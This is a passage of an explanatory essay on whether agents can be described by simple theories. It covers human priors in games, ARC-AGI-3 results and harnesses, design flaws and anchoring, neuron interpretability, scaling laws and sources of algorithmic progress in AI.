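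The rule works because large cities are in the news more often. If cities became famous for their beaches, and the famous city in a pair was larger only 40% of the time, the second player's score would fall to 47%. The rule is short, so a learner that prefers simple explanations could also discover it, but it would first need to see some examples, which an agent with the rule built in doesn't need.

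### A video game without its usual cues

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much effort people save by assuming a familiar world. They designed a game in which a small figure must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They then changed the graphics to remove familiar cues but kept the shortest solution the same. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

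| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects are plain blocks of colour | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as ice cream in place of spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
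| Plain blocks are hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All visual cues about objects are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 players did when both looked like plain blocks. But broad assumptions mattered more than specific ones. Players took about 2.4 times as long to finish when they couldn't tell what the objects were, and more than four times as long when they couldn't tell which blocks were objects at all, because they no longer knew where to explore. They were almost as slow when they couldn't assume that things that look alike behave alike.

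Each of these broad assumptions takes one sentence to state and is useful far beyond video games, which is encouraging for people who think a mild restriction is enough. But the assumptions are more specific than "prefer short programs", and together the cues changed playing time by a factor of 11. The true difference may be larger, because many players of the hardest version gave up even though Dubey and colleagues more than doubled the pay.

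Dubey and colleagues also trained a reinforcement-learning agent on versions of a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the platforms did not significantly affect the agent, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which treats similar patches of a picture alike. Even an agent that starts with no experience can therefore have a built-in assumption about its world.

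People finished the small game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 when the graphics gave no hints. The agent needed about four million in either case. Even with the disguised graphics, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. People still knew a lot that disguising the graphics could not remove, such as that games have goals and that things fall down. They may also learn more efficiently from the same experience, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

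Assumptions can also reduce the reward a player collects. Dubey and colleagues put a robot, a princess and several hidden rewards in another small game. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### ARC-AGI-3

The assumptions that helped Dubey's players most are close to those behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of puzzle games with no instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that sets reasoning tests for AI, released it in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers allowed only "core knowledge": objects persist and can collide, some of them pursue goals, and simple geometry and physics apply. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys. To keep the games varied, the designers compared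 description lengths, and counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

An AI's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes, $a$, compared with a good human player's number, $h$:

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%, and one that takes five times as many scores 4%. Because the ratio of human to AI actions is squared, halving the AI's actions quadruples its score, which makes progress look sudden.

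In March the best frontier model scored 0.5%. The best verified score in July was 7.78%, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). In September *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reported 62.7% for that model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads the December results in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) with 81.2%.

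These scores come from a standard setup, meant to treat all companies' models alike. In March each model received the same short prompt and no tools, and its whole reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize describes the September version as one that lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Another setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. It makes a large difference:

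| Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6. Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) credits Astra's near-perfect result to the surrounding software, or harness, and reports that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. But according to ARC Prize, the provider adapter adds no rules or hints about the games. It gives the model a better memory, which is closer to a hardware change than to an assumption about the environment.

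Other harnesses do contain such assumptions. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while seeing only three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. One of these harnesses helped only where its strategy fit the game. With it, an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

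Zeng and colleagues built a harness around a broader assumption, that a program can describe how each game works. The model writes such a program, tests it against what happens in the game and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this harness and 95% with it. However, the public games are easier than the private ones, and low-scoring games got a second run at a higher setting. GPT-6 Astra seems to do something similar unprompted. ARC Prize observed it turning game mechanics into logical rules, in a shorthand it had made up. Looking for a compact program that explains the observations is close to Solomonoff's method, so these results support the idea that a general preference for simple explanations helps an agent a lot.

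By contrast, Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, credits a competition entry's score of 75.56% on the public leaderboard to "many complementary design, inference and training choices" and no single component. Several of those choices were ways to fit a model with 176 billion parameters onto very limited hardware, and would have been unnecessary on a larger computer, so the result is weaker evidence against a simple algorithm than it may seem.

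All of these agents use language models trained on enormous amounts of data, so they started with knowledge of the world. The training may even have included similar puzzles. The foundation suspects this for its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used the right code for their colours without having been told it. ARC-AGI-3's private games are designed to differ from its public ones, which makes it harder, but not impossible, to prepare for them. The rise in scores could therefore come partly from better learning and partly from more relevant assumptions acquired in training.

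The foundation also kept a game only if at least two out of ten people could finish it at first sight. Dubey's hardest version might well have failed that test. ARC-AGI-3 therefore covers worlds that suit human assumptions. Its results show that a machine can learn those assumptions from data, without programmers writing them in. They tell us little about how well the machine would do in a world where the assumptions are false.

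## Design flaws: telling a defect from an adaptation

Bounded optimality gives an exact meaning to Kosoy's last source of complexity, arbitrary flaws. An agent's shortfall is the difference between what its machine could earn with the best program and what it earns with the program $l$ that it has:

$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) - V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

For a given machine, goal and set of environments, a feature is a defect if some program without it would do better, and an adaptation if every program without it would do worse.

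Kosoy requires flaws to be mild, which limits how much they lower the score but not how many bits it takes to describe them. Suppose a program contains 1,000 choices between two ways of doing something, and each wrong choice lowers the score by 0.01%. A designer who tosses a coin for every choice gets about half of them wrong and loses about 5% of the score. Listing the wrong choices takes about 1,000 bits, none of which follow from the machine, the goal or the environment. Mild flaws could therefore account for much of the complexity of a brain or a network.

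### How flaws arise

Evolution and most training methods improve a design in small steps, so they can get stuck at one that is good but not the best. Suppose a design scores 10, either of two changes alone lowers the score to 8, and both together raise it to 12. A search that tries one change at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 10.

Old parts can also survive because newer ones depend on them. The recurrent laryngeal nerve carries signals from the brain to the voice box, but it runs down into the chest, loops under a large artery near the heart and comes back up the neck. In a giraffe this detour is several metres long. In a fish, the corresponding nerve passes behind an artery on its short route to a gill. As our ancestors' necks grew longer and their hearts moved away from their heads, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each extra centimetre did little harm, while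 a new route would have required changes in how an embryo builds its arteries.

We can check whether the detour is useful, because in roughly one person in a hundred an artery develops differently and the nerve on the right side runs almost straight to the voice box. These people usually speak normally. The nerve also supplies the windpipe and gullet on its way up, but short branches could do that too, so the detour looks like a defect.

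Something similar happens in AI when developers train a finished model further. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that such training reuses functions the model's neurons already had. They also tested methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and most seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it.

Training can also reward a shortcut. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In all three trials, GPT-3 correctly counted 9 things when someone had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it counted 10 animals every time when someone had 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 used different methods for different kinds of object. That is a defect, because one method of adding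 would be shorter and more accurate. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake, but that could be because it learned a general method or because it just covered more cases.

Other shortcuts are harder to classify. In the board game Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it at both ends. This one rule covers the whole board, but a network that had learned to predict legal moves relied on many local rules, including one that applied only after a move on square A4 when B4 and C4 already held discs. Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 makes about 92. Some of the apparent clumsiness of these methods may be an adaptation to the way a transformer computes. A transformer can do only a fixed number of steps in a row for each token, so applying many narrow rules at once may be easier than following one long procedure.

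### The wheel of fortune

Psychologists have a similar disagreement about human error. Gary Marcus argued in the 2008 book *Kluge* that the mind is a clumsy patchwork, in which evolution added newer abilities such as deliberate reasoning on top of older systems that served other purposes. Memory is one of his main examples. A computer can fetch any item by its address, but people rely on cues and context, so they confuse similar events and fail to recall things they know.

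Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, try to understand human thinking as the best use of limited computing resources. Their method applies bounded optimality to psychology. Researchers first define the problem a person has to solve. They then assume a set of basic mental operations and how much of these resources each one uses, and work out the best algorithm the operations allow. Finally, they compare the algorithm with people's behaviour and revise their assumptions.

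Anchoring is one of the errors psychologists have studied. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number, their anchor, and adjust too little.

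Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, asked how much adjustment is worth the time. Their model considers small changes to the current estimate, one after another. It is more likely to accept a change if the new value is more plausible than the old one. After enough steps the anchor has no effect on the average estimate, but every step takes time. The best number of steps is

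$$t^* = \arg\min_t \left( c_e\, \mathbb{E}\,|\hat{x}_t - x| + c_s\, t \right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the estimate after $t$ steps, $x$ is the true value, $c_e$ is the penalty for each unit of error and $c_s$ is the penalty for each step.

Suppose someone's first guess is 20 minutes off, and each step halves the remaining error. The last three columns give the total cost for different values of $c_e$ and $c_s$, with the lowest total in bold:

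| Steps | Error left (minutes) | $c_e=1$, $c_s=3$ | $c_e=1$, $c_s=1$ | $c_e=2$, $c_s=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 23 |
| 2 | 5 | **11** | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | **14** |
| 4 | 1.25 | 13.25 | **5.25** | 14.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 15.6 | 5.6 | 16.25 |

With the first set of penalties for steps and errors, it is best to stop after two steps, when the estimate is still 5 minutes too close to the anchor. Further adjustment becomes worthwhile if the penalty for each step is smaller or the penalty for errors is larger.

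According to *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017), by Lieder, Griffiths and two co-authors, the model explains ten known findings about anchoring. It also fits earlier experiments in which people adjusted less when distracted, drunk or short of time. But the researchers already knew these results when they built the model, so a new experiment was a better test.

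Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, asked people to predict when a bus would leave and paid them for points. Rounds differed in whether people lost 30 points for each second they took and whether they lost points for errors. In the first experiment, the 24 people included in the analysis started from their own guesses. In the second, 43 people first had to say whether the bus would leave before or after a given time.

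The researchers fitted a straight line to the predictions, $\hat{x} = \alpha + \beta x$, where $x$ is the actual delay. The slope $\beta$ measures how far people moved from the anchor towards the actual delay:

| Anchor | Cost of time | Errors free | Errors costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own guess | none | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Own guess | high | 19.6% | 42.5% |
| Given time | none | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| Given time | high | 24.5% | 32.0% |

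In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were costly and less when time was costly, as the model predicts. The percentages are harder to interpret. The delays were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster's predictions would have varied less than the actual delays. Each cost also had only two levels, so people may just have switched between a fast and a slow way of thinking, as Lieder and colleagues acknowledge.

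Other evidence is mixed. If tired people have fewer mental resources, they should adjust less and so show more bias, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that grogginess after waking in the night did not increase the bias. *A Functional Model of Sensemaking in a Neurocognitive Architecture* offers a rival explanation, in which people make decisions by blending memories of similar cases. Blending pulls answers towards the average, which often looks like anchoring. The bias would then be a by-product of how memory works, and this explanation would need a further assumption to account for why the bias changes with the penalty for taking longer.

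The model also explains only how far people adjust from the anchor, not why they would start from a number on a wheel. Lieder and co-authors suggest that when someone asks about a number in ordinary conversation, the number is usually a clue to the answer. If so, starting from that number is an adaptation to conversations with helpful people, and it fails in a laboratory where the number is random.

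### Excusing any error

When slow answers lost points and wrong ones didn't, people could earn the most points by clicking anywhere at once. Their predictions still moved about 20 to 25% of the way towards the actual delay. Perhaps they cared about being right for its own sake, or a roughly sensible click took no longer than a random one. Both explanations are plausible, but a theorist could rescue the model from almost any result by adding a motive or a penalty afterwards. The same problem arises with explanations of brain wiring. *The Robustness of Anchoring in a Naturalistic VR‐Based Task* makes the general point that apparently irrational behaviour may be optimal by some measure the experimenter doesn't know about.

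Such a measure always exists, because a contrived cost function can make any blunder optimal, just as the contrived goals in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof can. The last step of resource-rational analysis, revising the assumptions when they don't fit, allows researchers to introduce such a cost function.

The explanation becomes testable if researchers fix the costs before they see the behaviour, as in the bus experiment. They can also use the same costs for several tasks, much as one pair of costs served for both the worm's and the macaque's networks. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a similar case, a model in which one limitation produces two biases. When the model draws only a few samples before settling on a belief, it tends to repeat its previous answer in one task and stays too close to an anchor in another.

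The patchwork view has the same weakness, because we can call any oddity an accident of history. That explanation is convincing for the laryngeal nerve, since we know the history and can look at people who have a shorter nerve. We have no such comparison for human memory. To establish that memory's design is a defect, someone would have to show that a brain with the same number of cells and the same energy supply could store memories by address, and that its owner would be better off.

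### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers can compare artificial networks that have different designs but behave identically. Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. Each neuron also has a value for every pixel, so researchers can display everything it does as another picture.

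One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the parents of the next generation. The software made random changes to the parents' networks and sometimes added neurons or connections. Nobody had to aim for a particular picture, but one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout and gave it random connection strengths. They then trained it to copy the skull by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every connection to reduce the error. The two skulls looked the same.

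The two networks were very different inside. In the evolved network, the left and right sides matched from an early layer onwards, and the neurons produced only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network had many more patterns in an irregular patchwork, and its two sides did not match in any of the 12 layers before the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one connection at a time. Varying some connections in the evolved network changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, but the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, the changes produced meaningless distortions. The researchers found the same contrast with two other pictures, a more common type of neuron, and random changes to many connections at once.

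Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the order in which the networks acquired their features. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later features such as eyes applied to both sides automatically. Gradient descent trained its network on the finished picture from the start. Evolution alone does not seem to produce the tidiness. In 2011, Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley ran the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder pictures as its targets, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals.

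Whether the trained network's tangle is a flaw depends on the goal and the environment class. Both networks draw this skull perfectly, but the evolved network has a large advantage if the tasks include drawing other skulls. Picbreeder's users in effect set this wider task, because they kept choosing pictures that could lead to interesting new ones. The apparent difference in quality may therefore be partly a difference in what the two methods selected for.

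The experiment also differs greatly from training a language model, which learns from an enormous variety of text. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many skulls might learn that skulls are symmetrical, but they haven't tested this.

### Neurons with one main job

Researchers' main evidence of disorder in larger networks was that single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each neuron. If that is right, the mixing is an adaptation to a shortage of neurons.

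In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata retrained it with newer improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100% of them were. Retraining would not have fixed a shortage of neurons, so the mixing in this network was mostly a defect. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than arbitrary mixtures. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

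Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that such figures depend on how many weak responses one includes and on what counts as one job.

Other groups have measured different things and reached compatible results:

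- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description of a model's workings needs no more neurons than it needs parts from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that researchers train to separate mixed concepts.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model that switches on only some groups of neurons for each token. They silenced the weakest 92.2% of the responses in those groups, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether they would respond strongly to a passage or not, compared with random text. Some neurons still turned out to be truly mixed.
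- At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had a one-line description, describing how the largest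 model handles a single token would take hundreds of thousands of lines.

These findings conflict with only part of Kumar and colleagues' view. They distinguish entanglement, where one part of a network does several unrelated jobs, from fracture, where several parts do the same job separately. They thought mixed neurons were probably a consequence of both, so the discovery that few neurons are mixed counts against widespread entanglement, at least at the level of neurons. But a fractured network could still have neurons that are easy to label, with one set for counting pencils and another for counting chickens. Kumar and colleagues had warned that studying neurons one at a time draws attention away from faults of this kind.

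One of Shone and Dunlap's results even fits the idea of fracture. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact. The model seems to recall facts by several routes, all of them readable. These extra routes might be wasteful duplication or a useful backup. Someone could test this by training a model of the same size with fewer routes and seeing whether it does better.

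A more direct way to find defects is to remove parts of a system and see whether it improves. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, scored the connections in a one-layer model by how much they affect its output and whether the effect helps. Some connections in a network are irrelevant or harmful, perhaps because many signals have to share a narrow channel. A connection is a defect if removing it improves the model, but sharing the channel may still be the best use of limited space.

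### Whether flaws make the theory irrefutable

If we may call any awkward feature a flaw, Kosoy's list can account for every possible agent. Let $F$ be the list of changes that turn the best program into the program $l$ that an agent really has. If we add $K(F)$ to the limit on the best program's complexity, we get

$$K(l) \le K(M) + K(\mathbf{E}) + K(U) + K(F) + c$$

This is true even if someone produced $l$ by tossing coins, because $F$ can contain the whole of $l$. A theory that fits everything in this way would be no better an explanation than "the neighbour is a witch".

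We could limit the length of $F$. Suppose an agent's program takes a billion bits. If the machine, environments, values and flaws together take 400 million, the theory accounts for the other 600 million. If the flaws alone take 999 million, it accounts for almost nothing. But a long list of flaws would not prove Kosoy wrong, because she expects many details of a mind to be as arbitrary as a coastline. It would mean the theory explains little about how that agent is built, which is what people who hold the no-simple-theory picture expect.

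Her requirement that flaws be mild limits how much they can reduce performance, and it might not be met. If engineers kept finding small changes that made brains or networks enormously more capable on the same hardware, for the same goals and environments, the flaws would not have been mild. Showing that flaws are mild is harder. One improvement proves that a design falls short of optimal, but failing to find any doesn't prove that the design is close to optimal, because nobody can find the best program for a realistic machine.

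Calling a feature a flaw or an adaptation also leads to different predictions. Removing a flaw should help, as it did in InceptionV1. An adaptation should change when its downsides change, as anchoring did in the bus experiment. Arbitrary flaws should also differ between minds that arose separately. If minds with unrelated histories, hardware and goals kept making the same harmful mistake, it would be very unlikely to be an accident, and Kosoy's list would be missing a source of complexity.

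## What AI development shows about short recipes and long networks

A trained network may contain billions of numbers that nobody chose, but the program that produces them can be short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training small language models, can recreate the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch. Its main code is two files of about 300 lines each, one defining the network and the other training it. For OLMo 2, a larger and newer example, the Allen Institute for AI published the code and data along with the weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

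| | Smallest GPT-2, with nanoGPT | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 30 kilobytes | 1 megabyte (allowance) |
| Data | 9 billion tokens, 18 gigabytes | 3.9 trillion tokens, 16 terabytes |
| Weights | 124 million, 250 megabytes | 7.3 billion, 15 gigabytes |

These sizes assume two bytes per weight and two or four bytes per token. The figure of one megabyte for OLMo 2's code is a round allowance, enough for about 25,000 lines. Even with that allowance, the model's weights are about 15,000 times as long as its code, and its data are about 1,000 times as long as its weights.

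The 600 lines of nanoGPT also rely on PyTorch, a much longer library. But Karpathy later wrote the same training process in about 1,000 lines of plain C without PyTorch, so the recipe needs very little of that library.

Training starts from random numbers, which a computer can generate from a short seed. If the machine does its arithmetic in a fixed order, anyone with the code, the data and the seed can recompute the weights exactly. So

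$$K(\text{weights}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{seed}) + c$$

The code and seed for the small GPT-2 take about 240,000 bits. If the weights can't be described in fewer than a billion bits, nearly all of that information must have come from the training data. Most of it belongs under the environment in Kosoy's list, because the data are the model's sample of the world.

People who favour the simple-algorithm picture can point out that the code contains nothing about grammar, geography or arithmetic, and that the same recipe can learn to continue melodies or protein sequences if given other data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness one much simpler process, which is training a program to predict a very large body of data.

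Sceptics can point out that a network produces gibberish until training sets its weights, and that its later abilities come from text in which millions of people had already displayed their separate skills. On this view, a short training recipe doesn't explain those abilities, just as a short order for one copy of every book in a shop doesn't explain what is in the books.

All three pictures allow a finished agent to be long, so we can't use this comparison alone to choose between them. A more informative question is what engineers had to change to make models better. The simple-algorithm picture gains support if they mostly ran the same recipe with more data and computing power, and the other two gain support if they had to keep adding new parts.

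### What more computing power buys

Researchers measure a language model's predictions by its loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3.9 corresponds to a typical probability of 2%, and a loss of 2.9 to 5.5%. For a fixed recipe, the loss falls smoothly as the amount of computation $C$ in training grows:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

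$E$ is the loss that remains no matter how much computation is used, because no model can predict text perfectly. $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers have to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used $E = 1.9$ and found $\alpha = 0.093$ for a modern Transformer.

Suppose such a network has a loss of 3.9, which is 2.0 above the floor. Ten times as much computation multiplies the excess by $10^{-0.093}$, or 0.81, and brings the loss down to about 3.5. Engineers would need about 1,700 times the original computation to halve the excess and reach a loss of 2.9.

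This short law relates resources to performance, as Kosoy expects a theory to do. But its constants depend on circumstances. Gundlach and colleagues mention another team that measured an exponent of 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. With that exponent, halving the excess takes only about 90 times as much computation. Researchers still have to measure the most important numbers in the scaling law, as they do with Price's equation for the foxes.

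Loss also measures only part of what people want from a model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning after pretraining.

A scaling law can't predict when someone will find a better recipe either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models on the same text from the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then.

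### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in the 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods with human knowledge built in. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each, researchers tried to program their own understanding of the subject into a machine. This helped for a while, but others overtook them with large-scale search or learning.

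The argument depends on computation getting cheaper. Suppose built-in knowledge makes a program as good as a general one that uses eight times as much computation. If the price of computation halves every two years, the general program catches up in six years for the same money. It then pulls ahead if it keeps improving with more computation while the built-in knowledge stays fixed. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) traces the scaling hypothesis partly to this essay. The hypothesis is that many AI abilities may come mainly from greater scale and not from fundamental breakthroughs in algorithms.

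In "The Bitter Lesson," Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and recommends building in only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. He therefore argues for a short algorithm that produces a complex agent.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson*, that human knowledge had only moved elsewhere. Convolutional networks were one of the great successes of learning in computer vision, but people had designed them to recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks is right that this is built-in knowledge, but it is very brief and applies to every kind of object, while older vision programs contained separate descriptions of edges and shapes. Transformers later matched convolutional networks on many vision tasks with less of this knowledge built in, although they usually needed more data.

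### Nineteen ways to train faster

The public contest modded-nanogpt, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, shows how a recipe improves from week to week. Competitors use eight H100 chips to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible. The starting program took 45 minutes. The twentieth listed entry, from January 2025, took 3.0 minutes, and competitors have lowered the time further since.

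That is a 15-fold speedup from 19 successive records:

| Record | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four changes at once, including a simpler response curve for neurons | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| A better step size and a new way to encode word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| Much longer stretches of text, with a faster program for attention | 7.2 | 5.0 | 1.43 |
| Extra connections that skip layers, and two smaller changes | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32 |
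| Muon, a new rule for updating the weights | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| The other 14 records together | | | 3.0 |

Each record cut the time by at most about a third, and most by around a tenth or less. One lowered a cap on the network's output scores from 30 to 15, which saved 5%. A reader would be unlikely to guess from this list that a single principle lay behind it.

The contest does exaggerate how much of AI progress consists of small adjustments. It began with a Transformer, so the largest change in the recipe had already happened. Several records adapted the program to its hardware and software but barely changed the learning method. One of these used 8-bit numbers, and another only installed a newer version of PyTorch.

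The adjustments are also short. If there were 40 of them and each took a kilobyte of code, the recipe would grow from 30 to 70 kilobytes, which is still less than a thousandth the length of the weights. A recipe with many adjustments can still have a short description length, although it would no longer be elegant.

### Where the larger gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues studied a longer period and compared recipes by the computation each needs to reach the same loss. If a new recipe needs an eighth as much computation as the old one, its gain is 8. They trained small Transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million weights, and removed one improvement at a time.

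Most of the changes gave gains of less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains, including the Transformer's, gives 21.7x, but the changes together achieved only 7.9x. Some of them presumably fix the same weakness, so a list of separate improvements can make progress look more varied than it was.

Before 2017 most language models used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's advantage keeps growing with more computation because its scaling law has a larger exponent.

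Another change corrected a mistake about how to divide additional computation between larger networks and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of it on larger networks. By their rule, a developer with 100 times the computation should make the network about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much data. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that the network and the data should each grow about tenfold.

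Extended to the amount of computation typical of notable models in 2023, the results of Gundlach and colleagues give these gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing network size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply. Both ideas can be described in a few pages.

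But the figure of 352 is an extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticizes an earlier version of the study for extending its results across five orders of magnitude of computation. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge, so the LSTMs may have performed worse than they could have. An earlier estimate put the total gain from 2012 to 2023 at a factor of 22,000, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data or many small improvements could account for it.

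Gundlach and colleagues also found that the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Networks that use only some of their parts for each token are about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any scale. If engineers train such networks with more computation every year, the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays constant. A researcher using the LSTM as the baseline could therefore record rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody had a new idea.

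### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in choosing data. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained networks using different combinations of the two, and compared the results on fairly easy question-answering tests. Better data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 from better recipes.

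The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. A model that added an effect for the recipe to an effect for the data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that recipes hardly matter. Many changes to recipes made it possible to train very large networks by keeping the numbers from growing out of control or the chips from running out of memory. Experiments with small networks can't show that benefit. Large networks may also cope better with poor text, which would make selecting text carefully less important for them.

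Better data is hard to classify as a simple or a complicated improvement. The 2019 collection used web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 people were training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. The principle of keeping whatever helps is short, but applying it produces a very long list of pages.

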